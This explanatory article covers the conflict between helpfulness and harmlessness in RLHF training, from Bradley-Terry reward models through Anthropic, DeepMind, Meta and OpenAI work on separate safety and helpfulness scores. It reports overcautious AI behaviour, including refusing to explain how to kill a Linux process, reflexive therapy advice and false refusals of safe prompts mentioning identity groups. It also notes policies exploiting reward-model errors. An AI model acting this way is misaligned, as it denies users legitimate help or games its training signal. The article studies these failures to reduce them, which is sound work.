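# The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness before Safe RLHF, and the use of separate reward models

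## How models are trained on human preferences, and where two goals can conflict

Companies that build chat assistants on language models train them towards two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked, as judged by human raters. Harmlessness is how well a response avoids causing or assisting harm. A good answer usually meets both goals, because most requests, such as for a recipe or a bug fix, involve nothing dangerous. The goals can conflict when a request is harmful, or when it is innocent but resembles a harmful one. A model that becomes more careful about these requests may also become less useful.

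*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in models trained at the AI company Anthropic. Eighteen months later, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Peking University, reported a training method that had made a small model both more helpful and more harmless. These findings can both be true, but understanding why requires knowing how the training works and what "conflict" can mean.

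### Where the two words come from

The vocabulary comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), also at Anthropic, who proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Bai and colleagues later set honesty aside because they expected other techniques to teach it better than human feedback does. Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that clearly attempts the task, asks for details it lacks, and suggests a better approach when the request is ill-informed, such as when somebody wants to build a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. They added that people and cultures differ over what counts as harmful.

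Askell and colleagues expected the criteria to conflict, and wrote that the best behaviour "will involve a compromise" between them. Their definition of helpfulness removes part of the conflict because it asks the assistant to attempt a task only if the task isn't harmful. Under that definition, a good bomb recipe is not helpful at all. They add in an appendix that if being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding a benefit always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness become a single criterion. They kept the two separate because active harm is easier to tell from a withheld benefit when each has its own name. The two criteria also merge only when considering one person at a time, since no assistant can serve everyone involved when a user wants a bomb to use on other people.

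Dai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness independently of harm, so a clear, complete bomb recipe would rate well for helpfulness. Defining helpfulness this narrowly keeps its conflict with harmlessness visible.

### From a choice to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score highly on a learned measure of human preference. The method predates its use in chatbots. In Paul Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared pairs of clips of a program's behaviour, and the program learned to behave in the preferred way.

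The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method for training language models on human preferences. Developers start with a model already tuned on example answers to follow instructions. They give it a prompt, collect two responses, and ask a person to choose the better one. Choosing is much easier than writing a good answer, which is a large part of this approach's appeal. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, so it may still be poor or even incorrect.

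The choices then serve to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. (Anthropic's 2022 paper calls it a preference model.) It is usually a language model itself, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

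P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice. In the 88% example, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B, so training changes the model most when it assigned a low probability to the actual choice.

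A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of harm can rank one response as less harmful than another, but it doesn't set a line between harmful and harmless, so both responses might be appalling.

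Researchers rank whole models in much the same way. Raters see one response from each of two models and pick a winner, and the researchers fit the wins and losses to Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's Elo − A's Elo) / 400))

Elo scores express the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with a lead of 100 points meaning a win in about 64% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points, so the 2-point lead above is about 348 Elo points, which again gives a win rate of 88%. Elo scores also have no fixed zero, so a rating of 1,200 in one study can't be compared with a rating of 1,200 in another.

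### Training against the score

The model being trained, called the policy, now writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human takes part in this loop. The usual algorithm in work on helpfulness and harmlessness is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. In Dai and colleagues' runs, PPO removed any further benefit from moving the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) more than 10% from its value before the update.

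Small steps can still add up to a long journey, and this is a problem because the reward model is only an imitation of the raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard warning: a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone more. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they part ways:

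total reward = reward-model score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

In practice, the software estimates the divergence token by token. If the policy assigns a token twice the probability that the starting model did, the logarithm of that ratio is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, the penalty for that token is about 0.07 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the outcome as a tilt, in which the policy still resembles its starting point but gives more weight to responses that score well.

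Bai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty rarely came to more than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Most RLHF implementations still include one as of 2026, according to Lambert.

The same method can train a model to be more helpful or less harmful. PPO with a KL penalty trains the model to increase its reward score, and what that score measures depends on which question the raters answered.

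### One refusal, two verdicts

Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning how to stop a program that is running on a computer. The assistant declines, on the ground that it is wrong to harm Linux processes or any other living being. This is a false refusal: the model has turned down a legitimate request because it looks harmful. A plain answer would have won easily on helpfulness. On harmlessness the refusal gains nothing, since the plain answer would have hurt nobody. (Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone for such cases. The instructions that developers attach to a deployed model play a part, and so do their guidelines for the training data.)

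Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organised answer. The full answer is more helpful because it does what the user asked, but the refusal is less harmful.

Now suppose that raters judge only which of the serial-killer responses is better. Each has to decide privately how to weigh harm against help. Suppose ten raters all agree that the full answer is more helpful and the refusal less harmful, but six of them give more weight to harm. The refusal then wins 60% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices would score it about 0.4 points higher, a margin that might also separate two slightly different cake recipes. The data don't show that the raters agreed about both helpfulness and harm and differed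 only in how they weighed them. Lambert makes the general point that modelling preferences reduces something with many dimensions to a single number.

Limited evidence suggests that raters agree more when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues collected labels both ways and found that raters agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so the improvement is real but modest. The annotation team had warned that crowdworkers might struggle to keep the two dimensions apart, and the researchers wrote guides to help them.

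### Three places to look for a conflict

When researchers report a "tension" between helpfulness and harmlessness, they may have found it in the labels, the reward model or the trained policy. Fixing it in one of these may not fix it in the others.

The labels conflict when people rank the same responses in opposite orders for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in the serial killer example. This conflict exists before training, so no training algorithm can remove it from the labels, but it does depend on which responses people are given to compare. Bai and colleagues imagine a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator". Such a response might be as harmless as a flat refusal and much more helpful.

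When a single reward model learns from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the conflict between the two goals can cause scoring errors. Refusals tend to win when the request is harmful and lose when it is innocent. These labels are consistent as long as the model can tell the requests apart, and Bai and colleagues suggest that theirs may in effect classify the request first and score the response second. A reward model too weak to do this will get one group of comparisons wrong in order to fit the other. Researchers can check for these errors by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Guessing would get half of them right. Training a separate reward model for each goal removes this particular difficulty, because neither model has to fit the other's labels.

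Even with separate reward models, somebody must still decide how to combine the two scores, because the policy gives only one response to each request. A high harmlessness score is also easier to earn than a high helpfulness score. Bai and colleagues observe that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on harmlessness when the prompt is harmful, and that learning to give this reply takes much less sophistication than learning to answer helpfully. A policy can therefore learn to refuse early in training and then refuse too many requests, even when both reward models are accurate on their test examples. Detecting this requires examining the policy's own responses to both innocent and harmful prompts.

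### The trade-off frontier

Even an improvement in the policy itself is easy to misread. In an invented example with scores out of 100, model A scores 40 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, model B scores 70 on helpfulness and 50 on harmlessness, and model C scores 50 and 70.

Model B scores higher than model A on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Model C scores 20 points higher than B on harmlessness but 20 points lower on helpfulness. If no other models are available, B and C form the trade-off frontier, the set of models where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. A lies below this frontier.

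So improving both helpfulness and harmlessness from a weak start does not rule out a trade-off between them. Moving from A to B improves both, but choosing between B and C means giving up some helpfulness for any gain in safety.

Claiming that a model beats the trade-off requires a stronger comparison. A model D that scored 75 on both goals would beat it, because it would be more helpful and more harmless than both B and C. A model that scored 65 on both would replace neither, because B would still be more helpful and C more harmless. It would join the frontier as a new option, and many developers would prefer it to B or C.

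A frontier also depends on the starting model, the data and the training budget. A bigger model or cleaner labels might raise every score, and if a new algorithm were tested alongside those changes, the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the algorithm. A fair test is to train the same starting model several times on the same data, varying the weight on harm, and then check whether the new method gets beyond the frontier formed by the best of those runs.

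## 2022: Anthropic measures the conflict

When Bai and colleagues published their results in April 2022, they knew of no earlier work that had explicitly studied the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. They found it both in reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and in the policies trained against those reward models. They suspected that their way of collecting data had made the tension worse, and later work provides considerable support for this.

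### Two kinds of conversation

Anthropic hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to chat with its language models. At every turn the worker saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful response. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers treated the less harmful response as the better one.

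The base dataset holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, about four per conversation. Later rounds of collection added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming ones. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Its researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, though they suspected that this sample was unusually hard.

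### What happened when the data were mixed

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They did this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and tested every model on both kinds of comparison.

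Reward models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other. To do much worse than guessing, a model must have learned a real difference between the two responses but ranked them in the wrong order. Helpfulness data train a model to score the response that does the task higher, and in a red-teaming conversation that is often the harmful response. A model trained only on red-teaming data makes the opposite mistake, because it has learned to score the response that holds back higher.

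Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured the effect in small reward models trained on the same data, which Anthropic released as HH-RLHF. In one test, the models chose between a refusal and a compliant response to a dangerous request. Models trained only on harmlessness preferred the refusal 96% of the time, and those trained only on helpfulness 0.2% of the time. In another test, the requests were innocent but contained alarming words, so the right choice was to answer. The harmlessness-only models were right 6% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 91%.

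Blending the data helped, and it helped large models most. Bai and colleagues found that the bigger models learned both goals well across a wide range of blends, while the smaller ones were more sensitive to the proportions. A second experiment changed the weight on harmlessness instead of the amount of data:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

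They also tested whether combining any two sets of comparisons would cause a conflict. Large reward models trained on a mix of article-summary comparisons and the helpfulness and harmlessness data did as well on everything as models trained on the summaries alone or the original data alone. So the conflict came from these two goals in particular, not from training one model on two tasks.

### A closer look inside small reward models

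Tanwar and Atanasova, at the University of Copenhagen, studied what goes wrong inside a reward model that learns both goals. They trained each of six small language models, three from GPT-2 and three from SmolLM2, in three ways: on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data, and on both. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, producing 54 reward models.

The mixed models were often worse than the specialised ones, even though they were trained on more data. Most of the loss was on harmlessness, where the mixed models averaged about 61% across the tests, against 71% for models trained on harmlessness alone. They scored about 50% on the helpfulness tests, one point behind the helpfulness-only models. One likely reason is that nearly three-quarters of the published dataset is about helpfulness.

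Tanwar and Atanasova also took the test items that at least one specialised model got right and measured what share of them the mixed model got right too, which they call retention. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. These figures look poor, since random guessing would retain half of the two-way comparisons, but the measure is harsh. It includes items that a specialised model got right by luck, and a mixed model can't be expected to reproduce those guesses.

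The researchers also examined individual neurons, the small units inside a network that respond more or less strongly to a given text. For each specialised model, they picked out the neurons that responded most strongly to its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered it by about a point at most.

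That shows that the shared neurons matter, but they might carry information that is needed for both goals. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these neurons from each specialised model into the mixed model and recorded whether the two transplants moved its accuracy in the same direction. The score ranges from −1, if they always moved it in opposite directions, to +1, if they always moved it in the same direction. On harmlessness tasks the shared neurons scored −0.5, while randomly chosen neurons scored about +0.4, which is decent evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the shared neurons scored −0.04, against +0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to show much.

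The main reason for caution is that these models are small. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, so all of them fall in the range where Bai and colleagues had found the conflict at its worst. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model trailed the harmlessness-only model on harmlessness tests by 19 points at 135 million parameters, by 8 points at 360 million and by less than half a point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models show no such trend. If the SmolLM2 pattern holds, a single reward model might handle both goals with little loss if it is large enough. Meta instead trained two reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, and gave Anthropic's finding as a reason.

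### Too harmless and not helpful enough

Early in Anthropic's project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to uneven progress on the two goals. During training, they used the reward model to score the policy's responses to new prompts, then compared these scores with those of responses in the original data. The policy's scores were close to the highest in the data on red-teaming prompts, but in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts. It had got about as much reward as it could from being harmless, mostly by learning to decline, and still had plenty to learn about being helpful.

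The researchers blamed the red-teaming labels. Workers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, so exchanges tended to get worse. The reward model's training data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, no sophisticated replies to harmful requests, so the model could not learn that responding like a "hostage negotiator" is better than flatly refusing.

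Anthropic collected the data this way to let workers exploit the model's weaknesses as fully as possible for separate research on red-teaming. In early versions of the experiment, which asked workers to choose the less harmful response, some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and they made mistakes. The researchers still recommended that others collect data in which workers mostly choose the better response, and they planned to do so themselves.

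In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they describe as a partial solution. This trained the policy more on being helpful, but it couldn't provide the missing examples of good replies to harmful requests.

The finished policies trained on both goals were very helpful, and much less harmful than policies trained on helpfulness alone. They were also a large improvement, on both goals, over the model they started from. But there was still a trade-off, because workers judging only helpfulness preferred the helpfulness-only policies. The loss of helpfulness may have been small. In a separate test on fairly easy prompts, workers preferred the policy trained on both goals to professional human writers 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only policy 51% of the time. Anthropic's researchers attributed this reversal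 to the unusual prompts.

### How much of the conflict came from the data?

Bai and colleagues thought that the tension was "partly due" to their data collection. They also expected some of it to be real, with caution slightly reducing performance. They did not try to estimate how much of the tension came from each source.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 responses that workers had chosen as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled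 the responses themselves and read each conversation once, so the exact percentages are open to dispute, but a figure near 12% fits Anthropic's complaint that its data contained few good replies to harmful requests.

The failed responses may damage helpfulness more than the harmful ones do. If confused replies consistently rank above harmful ones, training can teach a model to avoid harm by giving confused replies.

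To see what models learn from these data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models that had no extensive safety training. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. Adding the harmlessness data raised refusals of both:

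| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full dataset | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.10% | 33.74% | 0.08% | 61.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08% | 16.00% | 1.40% | 44.24% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.13% | 25.95% | 0.98% | 62.54% |

The models refused unsafe prompts about two to three times as often as safe ones, so they had learned to tell them apart. But they also declined many requests they should have answered. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and noticed many replies in which the model apologised for not understanding the question.

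The models seem to have refused some safe prompts because of identity terms rather than any sign of danger. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming prompts than in the helpfulness prompts. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every training prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms cut its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 34% to 23%, but also cut its refusals of unsafe prompts from 61% to 49%. This crude filter therefore didn't solve the problem, and the researchers did not intend it to.

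Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half of them attribute the trade-off to safety itself rather than to simplified goals or poor data. That is a fair criticism of how people have used the result, but it doesn't show that good data would remove the conflict. The audit didn't include training on a corrected dataset, and Chehbouni and colleagues accept that the two goals can contradict each other outright, as when somebody asks for instructions on how to kill.

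### Training models to do better than refuse

Anthropic had already tried changing the labels. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote that their earlier assistant had been evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness. They set out to train one that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections.

Their method replaces the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. First, a helpful model answers red-teaming prompts, criticises its own answers using a written principle, and rewrites them. The researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers. This model then produces pairs of responses, and another model judges which response in each pair better fits one of 16 principles, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers combine these roughly 183,000 judgements with about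 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a single reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both goals. The new models were trained with one reward model for both goals, which suggests that better labels can ease the conflict without scoring each goal separately.

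Two other differences confound this comparison. The constitutional models began reinforcement learning from a better starting point, after training on the rewritten answers. The crowdworkers were also newly instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which favours a model trained to explain itself over one whose reward model had learned from the old labels. The new instructions probably affected the scores of the older kinds of model too. The gap in harmlessness between policies trained on both goals and policies trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in the April paper, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for evasion. The measured conflict therefore depends partly on whether raters count a blank refusal as the best possible response.

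When trained too much with the new method, the models added stock phrases to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts, assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This resembles the earlier models' advice to seek therapy.

OpenAI published a better-controlled test in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model on when to refuse makes its responses depend too much on how the user words a request. For example, OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same information.

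Their alternative scores the response instead of the request. One reward model rates its safety from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

To illustrate with invented scores, a dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0, because the two scores are multiplied. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Multiplying the scores stops a model from making up for a serious violation by being very useful, and the helpfulness score rewards it for doing more than declining. Explaining a refusal and offering an alternative is close to the "hostage negotiator" behavior that Anthropic had wanted.

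Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse, and the other used a newer method. Human reviewers compared the two on prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the newer version's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the newer version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. OpenAI's production models showed a similar pattern, with GPT-5 scoring 90% for safety and o3 85%. GPT-5 was more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. But those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

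This result is strong evidence that refusal training had been reducing helpfulness unnecessarily, at least on sensitive prompts, but it doesn't show that the conflict has gone. In the controlled experiment, the new version scored slightly lower for safety in automated grading on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Much of the gain in helpfulness also depends on giving credit for useful alternatives. On OpenAI's four-point scale for automated grading, a flat refusal gets 1 and a response that offers concrete alternatives can get 3. Only a response that fully does what the user asked can get 4, and for some requests no safe response can do that.

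## September 2022 to July 2023: separate scores in Sparrow, BeaverTails and Llama 2

The practice of scoring safety and helpfulness separately, which OpenAI followed in 2025, dates back to September 2022. That month, five months after Anthropic published its measurements, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chat assistant that could look up answers with Google Search. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters two tasks. In one, raters picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received one rule from a list, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the assistant break it, and judged whether it had.

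The researchers trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model on the judgements. The rule model estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule, so its output can be interpreted on its own, unlike a score learned from comparisons. During reinforcement learning, they rescaled the two scores to comparable ranges and added them.

Training for preference alone made the replies much more popular with raters, but the policy broke more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training. Doing both gave the lowest rate, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting policy to the original model. These comparisons varied the reward and the training conversations, but they didn't compare training one reward model on the raters' judgments with training two. The preference score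 also didn't measure helpfulness alone, because raters picked the reply they thought was best.

BeaverTails, a dataset from July 2023, separated the two goals more strictly. It came from the Peking University group that published Safe RLHF three months later. In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to questions designed to provoke harm. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic had collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in different conversations, but every pair of answers in BeaverTails has both labels, so anyone can see where the two rankings conflict.

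BeaverTails annotators agreed on 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. Dai and colleagues found about the same level of agreement for a single overall preference. The two projects are only loosely comparable, but the BeaverTails figures give little support to the idea that separate questions make raters more consistent. The BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe.

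### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta used separate scores on a much larger scale in Llama 2, a family of language models it released openly in July 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, collected more than 1.4 million comparisons to train the chat versions, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. They cited Bai and colleagues' finding that helpfulness and safety (their word for harmlessness) sometimes trade off, and reasoned that it would be hard for a single reward model to do well on both, so they trained one for each.

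Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and rated how much better their choice was on a four-point scale. For the helpfulness data, they judged how well each response met the request. For the safety data, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and picked the safer response under separate guidelines. Under these guidelines, a good reply to a risky prompt deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks, and then gives further information if possible, which is much closer to Anthropic's "hostage negotiator" than to a flat refusal.

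Annotators working on safety also labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. Meta left out any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In 18% of the remaining comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe. Both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The model could therefore learn directly to tell safe responses from unsafe ones from only 18% of the comparisons, and another 35% taught it to prefer one unsafe response to another. Chehbouni and colleagues later found a similar weakness in Anthropic's data.

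The safe and unsafe labels helped to make up for this. Meta added a term to the Safety model's ranking loss that trains it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The term raised the share of unsafe responses that the model scored below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 73.0% to 90.4%. The share of comparisons in which the model scored the annotators' choice higher rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

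Touvron and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry loss to make use of the four-point scale:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − margin)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the margin is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference. With a margin of 1, a 2-point lead gives a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. In a test on helpfulness comparisons, small margins raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%.

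### How separate the two models were

Both reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The Helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and open-source data. The Safety model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10%. Meta found that this 10% especially helped the model rank pairs of safe responses.

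Touvron and colleagues tested both models on comparisons that they had held back from training, and on Anthropic's data:

| Reward model | Meta safety | Meta helpfulness | Anthropic harmless | Anthropic helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Anthropic's models trained on a single goal had scored far below chance on the other goal. Neither of Meta's models did, probably because each was trained on both helpfulness and safety data. The Helpfulness model came within 1.7 points of the Safety model on Meta's safety test, and the extra loss term accounts for about 0.8 points of the Safety model's score. The Helpfulness model was arguably already a merged model, and it did well on both goals.

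But these averages include many pairs of similar responses, on which any model does little better than guessing. When annotators had rated one response significantly better, the Safety model chose wrongly in 5.7% of safety comparisons, compared with 10.1% for the Helpfulness model. Touvron and colleagues argue that these clear-cut cases matter most for training.

Meta's researchers suggest that each model did best on its own goal because the tension between the goals "may confuse the reward model". That is plausible, but each model would probably have done best on its own goal even without any tension, since it had trained on more data of that kind. The Llama 2 paper doesn't compare the pair with a single reward model trained on all the data, which would have tested the benefit of separate models directly. Bai and colleagues found that large reward models perform well when trained on mixed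 data, which is a reason to expect the benefit to be small.

A revised version of the BeaverTails paper comes closer to testing whether separating the labels helps. Ji and colleagues trained one policy with separate helpfulness and harm models, and another on rankings that combined the two goals. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first policy beat Alpaca-7B in 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness, while the second beat it in 65.07% and 68.64%. But the first policy also used Safe RLHF's adjustable weight on harm, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from separating the labels.

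### Choosing which score to use

Sparrow's developers added their two scores to get a single reward, but Meta used a rule that selects one of them:

- Use the safety score if the prompt has a tag marking it as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Touvron and colleagues give an example of a response that the two reward models score very differently. A user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up. The response explains the steps, from promising high returns to paying early investors with later investors' money, and adds that such schemes are illegal. It scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness.

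If the prompt has no tag, the response earns 0.98 because its safety score of 0.21 is above the 0.15 threshold, and training makes explanations like this more likely. If the prompt has a tag, the response earns 0.21. Meta then converts the result to an unbounded scale by taking log(score / (1 − score)), which gives 3.9 without the tag and −1.3 with it, before a final rescaling. If the safety score had been 0.14, just below the threshold, the untagged response would have earned −1.8 instead of 3.9.

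The tag matters just as much for good refusals. In another of Meta's examples, the model refuses to help a user cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. The refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Without a tag, it would receive a low reward instead of a high one, and training would discourage it.

When the rule selects the safety score, being very helpful can't make up for being unsafe, which was sometimes possible with a sum like Sparrow's. OpenAI's later multiplication works similarly. The drawback is that the rule ignores helpfulness on tagged prompts, so a policy will learn to give useful replies to risky requests only if those replies get higher safety scores. That depends on how closely annotators followed the guidelines.

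Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 for its precision of 0.89 (the share of flagged responses that are unsafe) and recall of 0.55 (the share of unsafe responses that are flagged) on the safety test set. If the test set contained 1,000 unsafe responses, the threshold would catch 550 of them and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones. The threshold is therefore a backup, and the method relies heavily on the tags. On ordinary prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

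### What more safety data cost

Llama 2's chat models became more helpful and safer as development went on. They beat ChatGPT on both measures after the third round of RLHF, as scored by Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons. But each round also brought new data and better reward models, and gains over a weak early version don't rule out a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

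Touvron and colleagues looked for the trade-off more directly. They kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 0.1 million safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the least safe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. The researchers suggest that helpfulness didn't fall because the model already had enough helpfulness data.

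This is useful evidence about mixing data, but weaker evidence about separate reward models. The researchers used their supervised fine-tuning recipe, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the experiment doesn't test the rule for combining two scores. The helpfulness and safety results also came from Meta's reward models, not from people. Those models' scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings in a separate check, but the models may have the same gaps as the training data.

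An average over ordinary requests can also hide a serious problem with unusual ones. When the researchers tried the models themselves, they noticed that versions trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously. They trained a classifier to detect false refusals and ran it on two sets of prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, the false-refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% as safety data increased, or from one response to eight out of roughly 16,000. That increase would barely change the average.

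The other set had 210 borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. False refusals on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%. The trade-off was therefore concentrated in requests that resemble harmful ones, and could not be seen in the average helpfulness score.

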